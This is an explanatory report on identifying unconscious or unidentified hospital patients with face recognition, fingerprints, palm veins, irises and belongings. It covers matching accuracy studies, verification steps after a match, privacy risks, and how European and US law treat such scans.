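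In *Face masks versus sunglasses*, Bennetts, Johnson Humphrey and colleagues (2022) tested how well people match faces when a mask and sunglasses hide different parts of a face. This is the nearest substitute for a patient with an oxygen mask and taped eyes. The 135 participants correctly accepted 98% of same-person pairs when both faces were uncovered, 88% to 89% when one wore a mask, and 76% to 79% when one wore both a mask and sunglasses. The coverings therefore mainly led people to reject the right person, and barely affected how often they recognised that two faces belonged to different people, which was about 90% of the time.

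These scores are higher than Carragher and Hancock's, perhaps because the participants had already seen the same faces in earlier tasks. Three successive groups of participants did equally well over 13 months of the pandemic, so everyday exposure to masks doesn't seem to have improved their matching. Masks made no difference to some people but cut the accuracy of others by as much as 23%. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces, also lost less accuracy to masks. A hospital could use a short test to choose who reviews its matches.

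Relatives are much better reviewers than staff. In Carragher and Hancock's test, people matched the masked face of a celebrity they knew more accurately than the unmasked face of a stranger. But they were also too willing to accept a match. When one face in a celebrity pair was masked, participants accepted more than a third of the lookalikes as the same person, judging by the averages. A frightened relative who expects to find a missing husband may make the same mistake.

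### After a match

McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes how police in Florida arrested the wrong people after treating candidates from a face search as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate. A hospital would make the same error if it opened a candidate's record and prescribed from it without first confirming the patient's identity.

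Treatment comes before identification. The American Nurses Association's *Sorry, do I know you?* describes an unconscious man with severe facial injuries and no documents. His emergency care did not have to wait for his name. Surgeons operated without his consent, and eight hours passed before police arrived to establish who he was. They asked whether he had a cat tattooed on his back, and he did. They also asked about a scar below his left eye, but the nurse could not make it out because of the injuries. His wife, who had been calling hospitals and police departments, then identified him.

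Once someone is free to deal with the scan, a sensible order is:

1. **Compare the two photos.** Look for details such as the shape of the ears, moles and scars instead of a general likeness. Bennetts and colleagues cite a study in which training people to use ears and visible marks improved their recognition of covered faces.
2. **Check something that did not come from the app.** This could be a document in a pocket, a tattoo that the record mentions or an operation scar that fits the history.
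3. **Call the emergency contact.** Ask where the person is now and what marks they have, before describing the patient. If the person named is at home watching television, the match is wrong.
4. **Record the name as provisional.** Keep the temporary number on the wristband, note how the name was found and by whom, and do not merge the two records.
5. **Confirm or remove the name.** Someone senior should make this decision once the independent evidence is in, and tell everyone who has seen the provisional name.

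Jeon and colleagues note that hospitals normally require patients to give two identifiers, such as a name and a date of birth. If the app supplies both, they count as one, because a false match would make both wrong.

Before anyone confirms the match, staff can act on a warning in the record if doing so would be safe whoever the patient is. For example, if the record lists a penicillin allergy and another antibiotic would work equally well, they can use that antibiotic instead. They should not rely on an entry of "no known allergies", a blood group, or a medication list that would lead them to give a risky drug. Blood tests can often show whether a patient has taken a blood thinner.

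Calling the contact can also put a patient in danger. *Unidentified women in emergency services* (Sousa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports on 58 women who arrived without identification at a large hospital in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. Seventeen of them were there because they had been assaulted, and the attacker is often a partner in such cases. If a patient's injuries suggest an assault, staff should speak to a social worker or the police before telling a contact where the patient is.

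### After no match

When a scan finds no match, Misra and colleagues recommend following normal protocols and taking more pictures with different light, angles and positions. Two or three good attempts are enough.

Staff should not lower the threshold after a failed search, because they are then under pressure to accept any name that appears. A bigger gallery may be worth trying, but with a stricter threshold.

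If a patient stays unidentified for weeks, like the man in Los Angeles, staff can repeat the scan whenever swelling goes down or an oxygen mask comes off.

### Fingerprints, palm veins, irises and belongings

When an unknown patient is identified, it is usually without biometric software. Of the 58 women in Belo Horizonte, 22 had been identified by the time they left the hospital. Family members identified 16, friends 2 and the police 1, and the other 3 identified themselves. In 19 cases, someone produced an identity document.

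Of the 36 women who remained officially unidentified, 13 had given a name but had no document to support it. A face scan might have been especially useful for them. Staff could have compared each woman's face with the one photo under the name she gave in a national database, which is far safer than searching the whole database for a match.

Other biometrics avoid a covered or injured face but have problems of their own.

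| Method | What can prevent it | Who is likely to be on file |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Burns, dirt, dressings; very young age | People in identity, immigration or police databases |
| Palm veins | Severe burns, amputation, heavily soiled hands | Mainly past patients of hospitals that use it |
| Iris | Closed, swollen or injured eyes | People in the few national databases that include it |
| Documents and belongings | Loss, theft, or mix-ups at the scene | No database needed |

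Fingerprints need no cooperation, and the scanners are relatively cheap because many companies make them, according to *The application of a biometric identification technique*. Biometric Update's *Singapore emergency responders to identify patients with biometrics by 2020* reported that Singapore planned to let paramedics identify patients by fingerprint by that year, with access to national health records. Fingerprints work less well for young children. *Overcoming the challenges of iris scanning to identify minors* explains that a small child's ridges are close together and spread apart with growth, until the scanner no longer recognises the finger.

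The newest hospital test is too small to show how often fingerprints fail. In Schroers (2026), *Fingerprint-Based Patient Identification Technology*, staff at a simulation centre in Lisbon scanned 12 people playing patients and matched them all. Even so, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. The researchers did not record either error rate or how many attempts each scan took, and two of them worked for the company that makes the system.

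Palm vein scanners shine near-infrared light on the hand. Oxygen-poor blood absorbs the light, so the veins show up as a dark pattern. Karajizadeh, Khosravi and colleagues (2026), in *Palm Vein Biometrics*, recommend the method for trauma care because the pattern lies under the skin, where superficial injuries don't affect it. Their article is a letter without trial data, and they call for tests in emergency departments. A patient in shock has less blood flowing to the hands, which might weaken the pattern.

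Hospitals already identify known patients by the veins in their palms. *Right Care for the Right Patient Each and Every Time* describes a radiotherapy department with more than 20,000 records and up to 180 patients in treatment on any day, some with the same name. The department added a palm scan at the treatment machine, where staff had been picking patients from a list. Palm scanning suits this setting, but it can't identify someone who has never had a palm scan.

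Iris patterns stay the same throughout life, but an unconscious patient's eyes are closed. Clinicians often lift the eyelids to check the pupils, and could photograph the irises then if the eyes are uninjured. They would need a suitable camera and a database of iris images to compare against.

*Artificial intelligence in the pre-analytical phase*, a review for medical laboratories, gives error rates of less than 0.1% for palm veins, 0.2% for eyes and 1.0% for fingerprints. It calls these "false recognition" rates but abbreviates them as FRR, which usually stands for false rejection rate. The figures don't come from unconscious patients, so they are no basis for choosing an ambulance scanner.

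Belongings are the quickest evidence of identity, but they can mislead. The driving licence in a patient's jacket may belong to someone else, and bags get mixed up at a crash. Osborn and Easthope, in *Identification of the Incapacitated Patient in Mass Casualty Events*, warn that personal items and identification by sight lead to mistakes after disasters. They suggest using the scientific methods that identify the dead to identify living patients who cannot say who they are.

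New York's medical examiner identifies the dead by fingerprints, comparisons of dental or medical X-rays, DNA, sight and circumstances, according to *Identification investigations*. Comparing X-rays could also help check the identity of an unconscious patient who has a provisional name. Many trauma patients have a CT scan for medical reasons, and a radiologist could compare it with an old scan in the record of the person the patient is thought to be. An old fracture or a metal plate in the same place on both scans would be strong evidence that did not depend on the face.

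### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats a face template that identifies someone as biometric data and prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. An ordinary photo does not automatically count as biometric data.

One exception allows processing that is necessary to protect the vital interests of someone who is physically or legally unable to consent, such as an unconscious patient. Another covers medical care by staff who have a duty of confidentiality. EU countries can add their own conditions for biometric data, so a hospital also needs to check national law.

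The emergency exception does not cover a sleeping patient whom a nurse could wake and ask. It does not justify building the gallery either, because most people in it were healthy and able to answer when the hospital added their photos. A hospital therefore needs a separate legal basis for enrolment, such as explicit consent. It should also tell patients about the scan once they recover.

The EU AI Act regulates one-to-one checks much less strictly than searches. Its list of high-risk uses includes "remote biometric identification" but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Checking the patient in bed 12 against one chart should fall under that exclusion.

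A search for an unknown patient is harder to classify. The Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. An unconscious patient is not actively involved, but a paramedic holding a tablet 60 cm away is not really at a distance. A hospital would be prudent to assume the strict rules apply.

Under one of those rules, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If both had only the photos to go on and were each right 72% of the time, independently of each other, they would both accept 8% of wrong candidates but only 52% of right ones, losing almost half of the correct matches. It would be better for one of them to check the photos and the other to check independent evidence.

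The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Biometric Update has reported a provisional EU agreement to postpone them, and the European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for uses of this kind. A hospital should confirm the date in the final text before it signs a contract. The ban on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras has applied since 2 February 2025.

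### What US law allows

The US has no single law on face recognition in healthcare. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, lets hospitals and most ambulance services use and share patient information for treatment without written permission. If a patient is incapacitated, staff may also give relatives relevant information when they judge that it is in the patient's best interests. A supplier that handles patients' pictures for a hospital must sign a contract accepting HIPAA duties.

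HIPAA generally does not cover a company whose app lets people upload their own medical history, unless the company is working for a healthcare provider. People who enrol may therefore have less protection than they expect until a paramedic opens their record. Misra and colleagues say responders should handle what they see like any other patient chart.

State laws fill part of the gap. Illinois requires private companies to get written permission before collecting a scan of someone's face, and people can sue companies that don't. The law exempts information captured from a patient in a healthcare setting, so it probably wouldn't apply to a bedside scan, but it could apply to a company that enrols healthy people through a website. Texas and Washington have their own rules, with different exemptions.

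### The argument over face databases

Supporters of emergency face scanning cite patients who can't speak. Marwan Ali Anbar, the Dubai ambulance service's chief AI officer, told Gulf News that it is sometimes very hard to identify patients, "especially if they're unconscious and have no ID". Anbar added that the service does not turn away people without identification, but that linked data gives quicker access to medical records. Misra and colleagues go further and call for access to medical records from any location. They argue that a universal database would make matches more likely, and they expect people to enrol themselves or consent through a hospital.

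Critics worry about the other people in the database. Gideon Christian, who teaches AI and law at the University of Calgary, told Think Global Health that agreeing to a photo does not mean agreeing to a biometric scan of it. Christian compares privacy to a house that people don't leave open to strangers, and argues that society has come to tolerate these tools because people don't know how intrusive they are. The article cites Clearview AI, which collected photos from social media for a database that governments and police used.

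Christian also would not advise any agency to use the technology on darker-skinned faces. Think Global Health supports this with a 34% accuracy gap from *Gender Shades*, the 2018 study of gender classifiers, but the differences NIST has measured in false match rates are better evidence for the concern.

Some opponents worry about what the authorities might do with a database once it exists. Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that British police have used face recognition "absent a democratic or legal basis for a decade", quoted in Emergency Services Ireland's *Consultation on live facial recognition underway by government*. Carlo was talking about police cameras, but people who share that distrust may stay out of a medical gallery, or avoid hospital, if they think the police can search the gallery.

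The two sides disagree more about the gallery, the set of photos a face is compared with, than about the scan itself. Few people would object to a paramedic comparing an unconscious man's face with photos that he and others had chosen to provide. But an opt-in gallery will miss many of the people who most need it, such as newcomers to a country and people without a home or a doctor. A national identity database covers far more people, but most of them never agreed to have their photos used this way.

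A hospital can avoid much of this conflict by searching its own patients' photos first, with their permission, and deleting the bedside picture of anyone it fails to identify. If an ambulance service uses a national database, a law should limit searches to emergencies, and the service should log every search for an independent body to check.

Some patients also have reasons to stay hidden. *Caring for trafficked and unidentified patients in the EHR shadows* reports interviews about using biometrics in the care of human trafficking victims. Several interviewees saw the value of linking a victim's visits to different clinics, but many acknowledged that patients might find biometrics too invasive. Any gallery therefore needs a simple way for people to remove their photo or change their emergency contact, so that a scan does not result in staff calling a trafficker or a violent partner to the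 bedside.
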